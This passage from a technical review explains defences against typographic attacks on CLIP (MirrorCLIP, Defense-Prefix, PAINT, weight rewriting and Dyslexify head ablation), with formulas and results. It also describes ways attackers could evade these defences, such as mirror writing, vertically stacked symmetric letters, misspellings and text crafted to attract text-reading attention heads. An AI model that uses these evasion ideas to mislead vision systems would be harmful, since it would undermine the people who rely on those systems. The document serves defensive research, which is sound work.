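More recent work makes this kind of edit inside the encoder. *From Weights to Concepts* finds directions within each attention head from the weights alone, then strengthens or weakens individual directions. Its edits reduce CLIP's reliance on misleading correlations and its response to unsafe content. A direction devoted to writing would be a natural next target, and editing it in one head might do less damage to the embedding than deleting 256 dimensions from the output.

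### Comparing an image with its mirror image

All these learned matrices apply the same change to every image, whether or not it contains writing. *CLIP in Mirror* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) instead calculates a correction for each image separately. Its method, MirrorCLIP, needs no training. It relies on the fact that mirroring an image leaves a dog recognizable but usually turns a word into a meaningless string of reversed letters.

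CLIP's embeddings show the same difference. Across ten ordinary datasets, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its mirror image was 0.985. It fell to 0.823 after Wang and colleagues printed a wrong class name on each image.

If the word simply adds a vector to the object's embedding, the mirror image has nearly the same object part but a different word part. Subtracting one embedding from the other cancels most of the object and leaves mainly the writing. MirrorCLIP doesn't use the plain difference, however. It proceeds in three steps:

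1. It encodes the image as *X* and the mirror image as $X^f$.
2. It compares the two embeddings coordinate by coordinate. If a coordinate has the same sign in both, the method treats it as visual, and if the sign changes, as textual.
3. It adds the visual coordinates of *X* to the whole of $X^f$, and uses the result for classification.

As a formula, with a mask $M_v$ that is 1 for visual coordinates and 0 for textual ones, and ⊙ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate, the new embedding is

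$$X_v = X^f + X \odot M_v$$

For example, let *X* be (0.5, 0.3, −0.4) and $X^f$ be (0.5, 0.2, 0.1). Only the third coordinate changes sign, so $X_v$ adds the first two coordinates and takes the third from the mirror image alone, giving (1.0, 0.5, 0.1). In the ten datasets, about 7% of coordinates changed sign on ordinary images and 24% on images with a printed word.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on ten datasets with printed words and three sets of attacked photographs. They also flipped all the test images beforehand, which shows what happens if an attacker writes the word backwards.

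| Embedding used | Clean accuracy | Object accuracy, normal writing | Object accuracy, mirror writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only (plain CLIP) | 61.59% | 37.56% | 55.97% |
| Image with textual coordinates set to zero | 61.69% | 45.97% | not reported |
| Mirror image only | 61.38% | 55.97% | 37.56% |
| MirrorCLIP | 61.95% | 54.38% | 50.30% |

On the photographs alone, object accuracy rose from 47.42% to 68.69%. With a convolutional CLIP model, it rose from 37.84% to 74.21% on photographs, so the method doesn't depend on the vision transformer. Unlike the learned projection, the method doesn't lower average clean accuracy, but the encoder has to process every image twice.

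Most of the benefit comes from flipping the image. Classifying the mirror image alone gave slightly higher object accuracy than the full method, while setting the textual coordinates to zero gave much lower accuracy. The basis for the mask is also doubtful, because rotating the whole shared space would leave every similarity in CLIP unchanged but alter which coordinates change sign. The signs can still be a useful rule of thumb, but they don't show that particular coordinates encode writing.

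The mask does help against an attacker who knows about the defence. If a system classifies only the mirror image, the attacker can write the word backwards so that the flip makes it readable. Object accuracy then falls to 37.56%, the same as for plain CLIP with normal writing. Against MirrorCLIP, writing backwards lowers object accuracy only from 54.38% to 50.30%. Compared with using the mirror image alone, adding part of the original image lowers accuracy by 1.6 points against normal writing but raises it by almost 13 against mirror writing.

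The comparison can remove little of a word that looks the same in a mirror. Wang and colleagues tested five such words, "wow", "noon", "mom", "nun" and "minim", on three datasets. MirrorCLIP raised object accuracy by 5.3 points for these words, compared with 13.9 points for ordinary palindromes such as "radar", whose letters change shape when reversed. On the food dataset, it lowered object accuracy for the five symmetric words from 79.79% to 76.02%. Such words are rare in normal horizontal writing, but an attacker could stack symmetric capitals vertically. "TOMATO" written downwards looks identical in a mirror, so if CLIP can read vertical text, the method would probably miss it.

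## What does a learned defence prefix change?

Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui presented at a workshop of the ICCV computer vision conference in 2023, defends CLIP by changing the class descriptions. It inserts one learned token, written [DP], before every class name, so that "a photo of a dog" becomes "a photo of a [DP] dog". The vision encoder and the image embeddings don't change.

This can help because the embedding of "a photo of a mouse" lies close both to photographs of mice and to pictures of the written word "mouse". A dog wearing a tag that reads "mouse" matches it only through the writing. If an image embedding is roughly a sum of an object part and a word part, its match with a description **w** is roughly

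$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} \approx a\,\mathbf{w}\cdot e_{\text{object}} + b\,\mathbf{w}\cdot v_{\text{word}}$$

Defense-Prefix moves the text embedding of each class description away from images of the written class name, ideally without moving it away from photographs of the object. It leaves $v_{\text{word}}$ in the image embedding, whereas a projection is meant to remove it.

### One learned word

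CLIP's text encoder first looks up a vector for each token of a sentence in a fixed vocabulary. Training changes only the vector for the prefix token, [DP], which has 512 numbers in ViT-B/32. The encoder processes the prefix together with the class name, so the same vector can shift "dog" and "teapot" in different directions. The prefix can also precede class names that did not appear in training.

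Azuma and Matsui took the idea of a learned prefix from image generation, where researchers teach a generator a new token so that "a [V] dog" means one particular dog. They contrast the prefix with ordinary prompt learning, which trains all the words around the class name for one recognition task and must be repeated for each new task.

### How training finds the vector

Training uses pairs of images: a photograph from ImageNet-100 and a copy with the name of a wrong class printed on it. For each pair, the procedure is as follows:

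1. CLIP classifies the attacked copy using descriptions with the prefix. The defence loss $L_0$ is the cross-entropy, $-\log p(\text{true object})$, which is small when the true object gets a high probability.
2. CLIP classifies the clean photograph twice, with plain descriptions (probabilities $p^1$) and with prefixed ones ($p^2$). The identity loss is the KL divergence between the two results, which is zero when they are identical:

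$$L_1 = \sum_i p^1_i \log\frac{p^1_i}{p^2_i}$$

3. The optimiser adjusts the prefix to reduce the total, $L = L_0 + \lambda L_1$, with λ = 3.

In the invented example of an apple labelled "iPad", plain CLIP gives "apple" a probability of 4.7%, so the defence loss is 3.05. If the prefix lowered the similarity to "iPad" from 0.28 to 0.23 and left the other similarities unchanged, the probability of "apple" would rise to 88% and the loss would fall to 0.13.

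A prefix that pushed "iPad" away from everything, including real iPads, would lower the defence loss just as well. The identity loss discourages this. If plain CLIP assigns a clean photograph a probability of 90% for "iPad" and 10% for "mug", and the prefix changes these to 60% and 40%, the KL divergence is 0.23, which adds 0.68 to the total loss after weighting. Because the target is CLIP's original prediction and not the true label, the identity loss also discourages the prefix from correcting CLIP's existing mistakes on clean images.

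Azuma and Matsui started the prefix as a random vector and trained it for ten passes through the data on one graphics processor. Each step used one of 81 sentence templates, such as "a blurry photo of a dog" or "a sketch of a dog", so the prefix had to work in many sentences.

### Gains on attacked images

The table shows the results for CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Test | Plain CLIP | With prefix | Change in points |
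|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, average of ten datasets | 61.55% | 60.91% | −0.64 |
| Printed attack words, average of ten datasets | 34.59% | 44.20% | +9.61 |
| Attacked photographs, average of three sets | 46.82% | 64.52% | +17.70 |
| – Disentangling | 43.27% | 71.93% | +28.66 |
| – PAINT | 50.00% | 63.64% | +13.64 |
| – RTA-100 | 47.20% | 58.00% | +10.80 |

The average for photographs weights all three sets equally, although RTA-100 is by far the largest. Weighted by the number of photographs, the gain is about 13 points. On the ten datasets with printed words, the prefix recovers a little over a third of the accuracy lost to the attack.

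Accuracy on clean images fell only slightly on average, but the change varied by dataset. It fell by 3.9 points on a dataset of textures and by 2.5 on flowers, while it rose slightly on ImageNet and on satellite images. Accuracy may have fallen most on textures because their names are mostly adjectives, such as "striped", whereas in training the prefix came before the names of objects.

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) retested the prefix on 8,558 attacked images from newer collections. These included SCAM and attacks in which a multimodal model wrote the misleading text or planned its placement to suit the scene. The prefix raised object accuracy by 15.2 points, to 55.7%. It corrected 39.3% of the images that CLIP had labelled correctly before the attack word was added but mislabelled afterwards. It also caused errors on 3.2% of the images that CLIP had labelled correctly despite the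 attack.

In SCAM, which has the same scenes with typed and handwritten words, the prefix gained 20.2 points against typed words and 13.0 against handwritten ones. In the original results, the gain on photographs was nearly twice that on printed words. That difference doesn't show that the prefix works better against handwriting, because the photographs and the printed-word images show different objects and use different label lists.

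Hufe and colleagues trained a prefix for a larger model, OpenCLIP's ViT-L. They again found gains on all three sets of photographs, from 8 points on RTA-100 to 32 on Disentangling. Clean accuracy rose by 1.9 points on ImageNet-100, where they trained the prefix, and fell by 3.4 on aircraft. They suspect the prefix partly learned to classify ImageNet-100.

### Position, number and weight

Azuma and Matsui varied the method one choice at a time.

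| Version | Clean images | Printed words | Attacked photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CLIP | 61.55% | 34.59% | 46.82% |
| One token before the class name, λ = 3 | 60.91% | 44.20% | 64.52% |
| Token at the start of the sentence | 60.50% | 44.13% | 63.11% |
| Token at the end of the sentence | 61.09% | 37.82% | 55.69% |
| Two tokens | 59.57% | 43.41% | 60.41% |
| Three tokens | 47.30% | 34.23% | 48.07% |
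| λ = 2 | 60.93% | 45.31% | 63.21% |
| λ = 4 | 61.37% | 44.82% | 64.71% |
| Identity loss only | 61.72% | 35.19% | 51.16% |

Putting the learned token at the start of the sentence works almost as well as putting it before the class name, but putting it at the end works much less well. CLIP's text encoder lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, so a token at the end can't affect how the encoder processes the class name. This probably explains the difference.

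The exact weight of the identity loss hardly matters between λ = 2 and λ = 4. Results in that range vary by a point or two without a trend, and λ = 4 beats the chosen value of 3 in all three columns. At λ = 2.5, clean accuracy was 61.75%, slightly above plain CLIP. The reported 0.64-point drop in clean accuracy is therefore too small to distinguish from variation between training runs. Removing the identity loss, however, lowers clean accuracy to 55.43%.

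The prefix in the last row was trained with the identity loss alone, which uses no attacked images and only penalises changes to clean predictions. Surprisingly, it still raised object accuracy on photographs by 4.3 points, about a quarter of the full gain. Perhaps any extra token makes a description a little less like a bare name. But the same prefix gained only 0.6 points on printed words, so the effect may be specific to the small photograph sets.

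Generated pictures offer a rough check on the full prefix, as they did for the learned projection. With plain CLIP, pictures for the prompts "peas", "corn" and "flower" contained those words. With the prefix, the pictures still showed the right things, but the writing in them was nonsense. This fits the idea that the prefix makes descriptions less tied to their own spelling, though the evidence is only a handful of samples.

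### The same prefix in an object detector

An object detector locates and identifies the objects in an image. RegionCLIP is a detector that uses a CLIP image encoder fine-tuned on image regions. It compares the embedding of each region with class descriptions, so Azuma and Matsui could add a prefix to its class names without further training. They had learned this prefix on whole images with RN50x4, a convolutional CLIP model. To attack the detector, they printed a wrong name inside every object's bounding box in two standard datasets, COCO and LVIS.

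The usual score for detectors is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. Precision is the share of reported objects that are correct. A detector that reports more doubtful objects finds more of the real ones but also makes more mistakes, and average precision summarises precision across this trade-off. AP50, the measure for COCO, accepts a report if the label is right and the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 50% of the area they cover together. The measure for LVIS, mAP, also averages over stricter overlap requirements.

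| Collection and boxes | Clean, without → with prefix | Attacked, without → with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| COCO (AP50), true boxes supplied | 65.5 → 65.6 | 25.0 → 41.0 |
| LVIS (mAP), true boxes supplied | 50.2 → 49.9 | 31.9 → 38.1 |
| COCO (AP50), boxes proposed by a network | 29.6 → 29.6 | 11.0 → 14.4 |
| LVIS (mAP), boxes proposed by a network | 11.1 → 11.3 | 5.17 → 6.25 |

The gains of 16.0 and 6.2 come from tests in which RegionCLIP was given the true boxes and only had to label their contents. When it has to find the boxes itself, as a working detector must, the gains shrink to 3.4 and 1.1. This is partly because all scores are lower in this setting, but the prefix also recovers a smaller share of the loss caused by the attack. It recovers 18% on both datasets, compared with 40% on COCO and 34% on LVIS when the boxes are given. The experiment is stronger evidence that the prefix still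 works after the image encoder is fine-tuned than that it makes a detector safe.

### Descriptions that mention the writing

A description can also mention the attack word directly, with no learned token. In *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) took 500 ImageNet images with a wrong class name printed on them and first had CLIP choose between "an image of" the object and "an image of" the attack word. They then added versions ending in "with a word … written on top of it", which named the attack word. Accuracy improved by 30% for the smaller of two CLIP models and by 58% for the larger. With these additions, a picture of a cat with "dog" written on it has a description that matches both the cat and the word, so the writing no longer favours the wrong animal.

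Writing such descriptions requires knowing the attack word. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by running text-recognition software on the image and adding the text it found to the prompt, along with descriptions of any logos. This lowered attack success by up to 15%, though text remained the most effective kind of attack. The method requires running extra software on every image, whereas a learned prefix works without any information about the image.

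Azuma and Matsui trained and tested Defense-Prefix on exact class names, so their results don't show whether it works against misspellings. Qraitem and colleagues searched web images for text that misleads CLIP without spelling out a class name, and found that "senors" can stand in for "senior" and "J^P^N" for "Japan". The prefix may move a class description away from the correct spelling but leave it close to a misspelling.

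Other recent work on learned prompts addresses attacks that change pixels too slightly for people to notice. Robustness to these attacks is no evidence of robustness to legible words. Chen et al. (2026), in *Discrete Latent Features Ablate Adversarial Attack*, train prompts on such images while keeping the prompts close to hand-written ones, which serves a similar purpose to the identity loss. *TAME* (2026) adapts prompts at inference time.

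### What stays in the image embedding

Because Defense-Prefix doesn't change the image encoder, an archive can keep the embeddings it has already stored for millions of pictures. Only the class descriptions have to go through the text encoder again. The user can also choose whether to include the prefix in each query, using "a [DP] python" to search for snakes and leaving the prefix out to search for book covers with "Python" in the title. But a different CLIP model needs its own prefix vector, since each text encoder has its own token vectors.

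The written word also remains in every stored embedding, so it still affects searches that compare image embeddings with one another and classifiers trained directly on the embeddings. Lu and colleagues note that the method depends on an interface with class names, as in CLIP. A system that uses only the image encoder, as many multimodal language models do, has nowhere to put the prefix, so protecting it requires changing the encoder or the image.

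## Can the encoder be repaired by averaging old and retrained weights?

Fine-tuning CLIP (training it further) on attacked images can make its image encoder respond less to writing, but fine-tuning often makes a model worse at tasks the new images don't cover. This is a serious drawback for CLIP because people use it to recognize classes it wasn't trained on. PAINT, which Ilharco and colleagues proposed in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, limits the damage by averaging the encoder's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

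### Why fine-tuning does damage elsewhere

Suppose the training image is a dog with "teapot" printed on it. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's weights to raise the probability of "dog". The encoder uses the same weights for satellite images, car models and everything else CLIP can recognise, but the training loss contains no term for those, so fine-tuning can improve the result for the dog while harming recognition of satellite images.

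Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, fine-tuned a convolutional CLIP model on a single image of an object with "iPod" written on it. The model then resisted many of the attacks, but it associated the text "iPod" with the object in the training image, recognised fewer ordinary iPods, or both. In a larger experiment with standard ImageNet and Places classifiers, they fine-tuned on a few altered images from one class, such as cars with wooden wheels. This corrected errors in that class, but in other classes it typically caused more errors than it fixed. Training on so few images is an extreme case, and a larger, more varied set should do less harm.

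### What α controls

PAINT starts with the original weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tunes a copy to get $\theta_1$. It then combines the two:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Setting α = 0 gives the original CLIP, and α = 1 gives the fully fine-tuned model. If a weight was 0.80 before fine-tuning and 0.40 afterwards, α = 0.25 gives 0.70. (Afzali and colleagues reverse α when they describe PAINT, so their α = 1 is the original.) The result is a single network that is the same size as the original and takes no more compute to run.

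An invented example shows how an intermediate α can keep both abilities. It assumes that CLIP's similarities change linearly with α. The first image is an apple labelled "iPad", which the original model gets wrong by a similarity margin of 0.03. The second is a satellite image of a river, which the original model gets right but the fine-tuned model mistakes for a highway.

| α | Apple: lead of "apple" over "iPad" | Satellite image: lead of "river" over "highway" | Correct answers |
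|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | −0.030 | +0.040 | river only |
| 0.4 | +0.018 | +0.012 | both |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | +0.090 | −0.030 | apple only |

With any α between 0.25 and 0.57, the averaged model labels both images correctly. On each image, the correct label has a smaller lead than it does in the better of the two original models, but a small lead is enough. If fine-tuning had hurt performance on the satellite image more, there might be no α that works for both. The user therefore has to test several values on held-out images, some with attack words and some from the tasks that CLIP should still be able to do.

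The project's demonstration follows the same pattern. The model must learn to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST while preserving its accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. With ViT-B/32 and α at about 0.25, which applies about a quarter of the change in the weights, accuracy rises by around 50 points on MNIST and barely falls on CIFAR-10.

### Why an average of two networks works at all

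Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks normally produces a network that doesn't work. One network may detect letters with its tenth neuron and the other with its fiftieth, so the average mixes a letter detector with something unrelated. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because $\theta_1$ starts as a copy of $\theta_0$, and a short training run leaves most neurons doing roughly what they did before.

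The straight-line assumption in the example also has some support. Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, draw on earlier findings that averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same model gives nearly the same features as averaging the features themselves. They apply the idea to an original model and its fine-tuned copy. For one output *f* of the network, the gap between the two kinds of average is

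$$\delta = \big|\,f(\theta_\alpha) - \big[(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0) + \alpha f(\theta_1)\big]\,\big|$$

and it satisfies

$$\delta \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_0\rVert^2 + \text{a higher-order remainder}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ limits how sharply the output can curve as the weights change. Because the distance between the networks enters as a square, halving it cuts the main term to a quarter. This favours short fine-tuning runs with small steps.

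Kim and Do also state that the gap is smaller between an original and its fine-tuned copy than between two different fine-tuned copies, if the first pair is closer together. Their proof compares only the upper limits on the two gaps, which doesn't settle which gap is larger. Their numerical check used an artificial quadratic function in place of a real network's loss. The stronger evidence for PAINT is that the averaged models work. On nine tasks where plain CLIP does poorly, Ilharco and colleagues raised accuracy by 15 to 60 points and kept ImageNet accuracy within one point of the original. The method also worked better in larger models and could patch a single model for several tasks.

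### Patching against written words

For typographic attacks, the patching task is to name the object in an image with the wrong class name printed on it. Ilharco and colleagues reported that patching made CLIP less susceptible to these attacks.

Azuma and Matsui later trained their own PAINT model on ImageNet-100 with printed words. They made three passes through the data, or 2,400 steps with 16 images each, at a learning rate of at most 0.00001. The total of 38,400 image presentations is tiny compared with CLIP's original training. On ten datasets, average object accuracy on images with printed attack words rose by 15.3 points to 49.93%, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1.9 points to 59.63%. Based on these figures, PAINT improves overall accuracy when more than about one image in nine carries an attack word.

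Training on one set of classes protected others. Object accuracy rose on all ten datasets, including several with classes very unlike those of ImageNet-100. It rose by 12 points on car models, 12 on satellite images and 24 on flowers, but only 4 on aircraft. Ilharco and colleagues similarly found, in a more general setting, that patching on one task sometimes improved accuracy on a related task with entirely different classes. Protection probably transfers because the encoder learns something about printed words that doesn't depend on the object behind them. However, the new datasets had the same kind of computer-printed text as the training images, so these results are evidence of transfer to new objects and words, but not to handwriting.

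The damage also varied by dataset. Clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on ImageNet, but it fell by 3.4 on car models, 3.6 on food and 4.8 on satellite images. Since the training images came from ImageNet, fine-tuning probably offset some of the damage there. Anyone who chooses α using only ImageNet's clean accuracy could therefore underestimate the damage in other uses.

Unlike Defense-Prefix, PAINT alters the image embeddings, so an archive that adopts it has to run every stored picture through the new encoder.

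### Rewriting what one word means to a layer

Before PAINT, Santurkar and colleagues had tried a much narrower repair, which made CLIP treat the written word "iPod" as a blank area. They treated a layer as a lookup table. The vector that enters the layer at some position in the image is the key, and the vector that comes out is the value. The edit should give the key for "iPod" the value that the layer produces for blank paper, while leaving other keys alone. Their update to the layer's weights *W* is

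$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{T}$$

Here *d* is the main direction of the keys for the written word, and *C* summarises the keys found in other images. Only Λ is learned. Before the layer's nonlinear steps, the output for any key *k* changes by Λ multiplied by the number $d^{T}C^{-1}k$. The edit therefore changes the output a lot for keys that resemble the word's keys, and not at all for keys where this number is zero.

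The edit needed only one example, either a photograph of a teapot with the handwritten word "iPod" or an ImageNet picture of a can opener with the word typed on it, along with a copy in which a white patch covered the word. Editing the last suitable layer of CLIP's ResNet-50 took little more than a minute. The test used photographs of six household objects, among them a mug, a vase and a wine bottle, with "iPod" written on a piece of paper attached to each. CLIP had recognised the objects with blank paper attached, so the word caused the errors it made before the edit. The edit corrected all of these errors, whichever example it used.

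The result from the typed example is more impressive because the edit also worked on handwriting and on objects other than the can opener. But the researchers tested only one attack word, which they knew in advance. An attacker can choose any word, and separate edits for every word in a dictionary would probably interfere with one another. PAINT trains on many words at once, so it is much better suited to an unknown attack.

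### Weight edits since 2022

Kim and Do returned to the same six objects in 2025. They calculate a direction for each class by comparing its average features before and after training, which they call a class vector, κ. For an object with and without writing, they form

$$z_{\text{edit}} = -1.5\,(\kappa_{\text{object with text}} - \kappa_{\text{object}})$$

The difference in brackets should represent what writing adds to the object, and the negative factor subtracts more than the full difference. One version adds $z_{\text{edit}}$ to the encoder's output whenever an image sufficiently resembles the class. The other builds the change into the weights by training the last layer's MLP and normalisation on four images. The average accuracies were as follows.

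| Images and method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original CLIP | 75.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Attacked, original CLIP | 48.9% | 76.7% | 38.9% |
| Attacked, output shifted | 88.9% | 98.9% | 93.3% |
| Attacked, weights edited | 98.9% | 99.0% | 93.3% |
| Attacked, ordinary retraining | 80.0% | 66.7% | 98.8% |

The test is too small for these high percentages to be strong evidence. It has about 15 images per object, most of them rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of a few originals, so the training and test images can be nearly identical. In ViT-B/16, the edited model also did much better on attacked images than the original did on clean ones, which removing the word can't explain. The training moves all images of a class towards one target vector, so it probably taught the model to recognise those particular objects as well. Because each edit belongs to a known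 class, the method also does little to help someone who wants to use CLIP with a new list of labels.

A more natural successor to PAINT would be task arithmetic, in which researchers add or subtract the whole change in weights that fine-tuning produces. This change, $\tau = \theta_1 - \theta_0$, is called a task vector, and the edited model has the weights

$$\theta_0 + \lambda\tau$$

When λ is between 0 and 1, the task arithmetic formula is the same as PAINT's. But λ can also be negative, so one could fine-tune a copy of CLIP to name the written word and ignore the object, then subtract the resulting weight change from the original model. Researchers have subtracted task vectors in this way to make language models less toxic. Kim and Do exclude task vectors from their typographic test because they affect a whole task rather than a single class. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have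 tested task arithmetic against typographic attacks on CLIP, so it remains unclear whether subtracting the ability to read would leave object recognition intact.

Work on the problem has moved towards removing chosen components. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) estimates how much each component of a network contributes to a prediction, then sets a selected group to zero. For CLIP's ViT-B/16, the components were chosen to correct errors caused by computer-printed attacks without changing predictions on clean images. On real photographs from the Disentangling set that were not used in the selection, object accuracy rose from 54% to 86%. The method needs no fine-tuned copy of the encoder. Hufe and colleagues also avoid fine-tuning, which they regard as a drawback of earlier defences, and look specifically for the attention heads that carry text.

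## What happens when the attention heads that read text are switched off?

An attention head can influence CLIP's label only through the vectors it adds to the tokens. If a few heads carry most of the information about writing to the class token, setting their contributions to zero should weaken a typographic attack without any training. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five OpenCLIP vision transformers, from ViT-B with 144 heads to ViT-bigG with 576. Hufe and colleagues presented a revised version at the ICLR conference in 2026, with a better way of choosing the heads. They call the method Dyslexify and the resulting models dyslexic.

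### Scoring heads by where they look

The typographic attention score uses the weights that a head gives the image patches when it updates the class token. It is the share of this patch weight that falls on patches containing text. If $A_t(x)$ is the weight that a head gives to patch *t* of image *x*, and *D* is a set of images with writing in known places, the head's score is

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text patches}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{all patches}} A_t(x)}$$

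The score is 0 for a head that ignores the text patches and 1 for a head that attends only to them. In this invented example, two of an image's six patches contain text.

| Head | Weight on the class token | Weight on the four patches without text | Weight on the two patches with text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.42 / 0.60 = 0.70 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.90 = 0.33 |
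| C | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80 |

Head B weights all patches equally, so its score is the share of patches with text, two out of six. Head C has the highest score, although it gives the text only 4% of its total weight and would pass on very little of the word. The score therefore measures how a head divides its weight among the patches, regardless of how much weight they get in total.

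Hufe and colleagues adapted the idea from a method that detects malicious instructions in language models' input by tracking attention. They took 10,000 photographs that contained little text and added text at the bottom centre of each, so they knew which patches contained the added text.

A ViT-B head that spread its attention evenly would score 0.214, the equivalent of three of the image's 14 rows of patches. All the heads averaged 0.269, with a standard deviation of 0.146, so most did not attend especially to the text. The few that scored about three times the average were all in the second half of the network.

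With a fixed position, a head that attends mostly to the bottom of every picture, perhaps because the ground is usually there, would also get a high score. A high score therefore only makes a head a candidate for removal, and the team had to test what removing it does.

### Choosing heads one at a time

ViT-B's 144 heads can form about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets, far too many to try. Dyslexify uses a greedy search, which settles each head in turn and never goes back:

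1. Rank all the heads by their typographic attention score.
2. Set the next head's contribution to zero, along with those of the heads already chosen, and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images.
3. Keep the head in the set if removing it helps against the attack, and skip it otherwise.
4. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by 1 point from that of the original model.

Suppose a model has a clean accuracy of 75.0% and an object accuracy of 47.0%. Removing the top-ranked head changes clean accuracy to 74.9% and object accuracy to 51.0%, so that head is added to the set. Removing the second head as well leaves object accuracy at 51.0%, so the search restores it. Removing the first and third heads together gives a clean accuracy of 74.6% and an object accuracy of 56.0%, so the third head is also added. If removing a fourth head would lower clean accuracy to 73.9%, a loss of 1.1 points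 from the original, the search would end without adding it.

A greedy search can miss heads that do the same job. If two heads carry the attack word, removing either one alone may change nothing, because the other still carries it. The search would then skip both, even though removing them together would weaken the attack.

The selected sets are small.

| Model | Heads removed | All heads | Share |
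|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 144 | 5.6% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 288 | 10.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 384 | 6.2% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 480 | 6.0% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 576 | 4.5% |

The original search removed heads in order of score, without skipping any, until clean accuracy had dropped by a point, which took out 59 heads in ViT-bigG. The revised search removed fewer than half as many and protected the model about as well. Object accuracy rose from 72.6% to 72.9% on RTA-100 and did not change on the Disentangling photographs. It fell by 2.7 points on PAINT (three photographs) and rose by 1.3 points on images with overlaid words. Many of the 59 heads therefore attended to text without contributing much to the attack. This supports Liu and colleagues' objection that attention to text doesn't show what a head passes on.

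The search runs the model repeatedly without computing gradients, so it uses little memory. All five models, including those with more than a billion parameters, fit on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, whereas training a Defense-Prefix on that card failed for models larger than ViT-L. On a much faster processor, Nvidia's H200, the search with the full ImageNet-100 training set took about an hour for ViT-B and 6.5 to 7 hours for ViT-L and ViT-H. Hufe and colleagues report that searching with a much smaller random sample selects nearly the same heads. After the search, the defence doesn't increase the time the model needs to process each image.

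### What the ablation leaves in place

A head updates every token in its layer, but Dyslexify removes only its contribution to the class token. If *C* is the set of chosen heads and $a^{l,h}$ is what head *h* in layer *l* adds to the class token, the attention part of that layer now computes

$$z^{l} = z^{l-1} + \sum_{h\,\notin\,C} a^{l,h}$$

The same heads update the patch tokens as before. This limits the disturbance in a classifier, because CLIP's image embedding comes from the class token alone.

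Switching off these heads also leaves the written word in the patch tokens, and a head that is still on can copy it to the class token in a later layer. Some of the attacks that still succeed may work this way. The team warns that many multimodal systems use the patch tokens directly, so protecting the class token may protect those systems less.

### Turning the heads up and down

Ablation can only switch a head off. To find out whether the attack gets stronger or weaker with the heads' attention to the image, Hufe and colleagues also reweighted that attention. They gave the class token a fixed weight α in each chosen head and scaled the patch weights to share what was left:

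$$A'_{\text{class}} = \alpha, \qquad A'_t = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_t}{\sum_{s} A_s}$$

In the invented example, head A originally gives the text patches a weight of 0.42. With α = 0.9, the total weight on all the patches is only 0.10, of which the text patches get 0.07. With α = 0, the text patches get 0.70. Changing α therefore changes the total weight on the image patches but not the proportion of it that each patch gets.

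The team varied α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on ImageNet-100-typo, their set of images with overlaid words. As α increased, the probability of the attack word fell and that of the true object rose. Lowering α had the opposite effect and made the attacks stronger. (A figure caption in the paper reverses the direction, but the equation and the main text agree on this one. Liu and colleagues, who reuse the formula, likewise set α to 1 to shut out the patches completely.)

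This is better evidence than the correlation between high scores and readable words in the probes, because the image stays the same while the attention changes, and the model's answer shifts as expected in both directions. But the reweighting affects all the patches, including those that show the object. If the chosen heads also carry some information about the object, a high α blocks that too. The rise in the object's probability shows only that blocking the word helps the model more than blocking any object information hurts it.

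The two interventions also differ slightly in that a head with α = 1 still adds a vector based on the class token's own content, while an ablated head adds nothing.

The class token appears to act as an attention sink for these heads, meaning that it takes up weight they don't use elsewhere. Attention weights have to add up to 1, so when an image contains nothing relevant to a head, the weight must still go somewhere. The evidence comes from head 5 in layer 6, which has the highest typographic attention score in ViT-B and which Hufe and colleagues also used as a rough text detector. Ordinary images fell into two groups, one where the head put little weight on the image patches and one where it put a lot, and the team found incidental writing in the second group. In the first group, the head left more of its weight on the class token.

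If the other chosen heads also take little information from the patches when an image contains no text, that would explain why removing them does so little harm on clean images. However, the detailed evidence comes from only one head in the smallest model.

The same findings could help an attacker. Hufe and colleagues note that an attacker could design text to draw more attention from these heads, which would make attacks on an unprotected model more effective. This would fail against a protected model because the heads no longer write to the class token. The attacker would need text that influences the class token through the remaining heads.

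### Gains on photographs and overlays

The table shows object accuracy after ablation with the revised search, followed by the change in points from the original model in brackets. The last column shows the change on clean ImageNet-100 images.

| Model | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | ImageNet-100-typo | Clean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 68.3% (+12.0) | 85.0% (+31.1) | 72.7% (+14.6) | 66.8% (+19.9) | +0.6 |
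| ViT-L | 71.0% (+16.6) | 60.6% (+10.0) | 76.4% (+14.6) | 72.2% (+20.3) | −0.2 |
| ViT-H | 68.3% (+15.2) | 72.2% (+26.7) | 70.9% (+21.8) | 75.3% (+21.3) | −0.3 |
| ViT-G | 62.0% (+12.0) | 67.2% (+9.4) | 71.8% (+16.4) | 68.8% (+22.1) | −0.7 |
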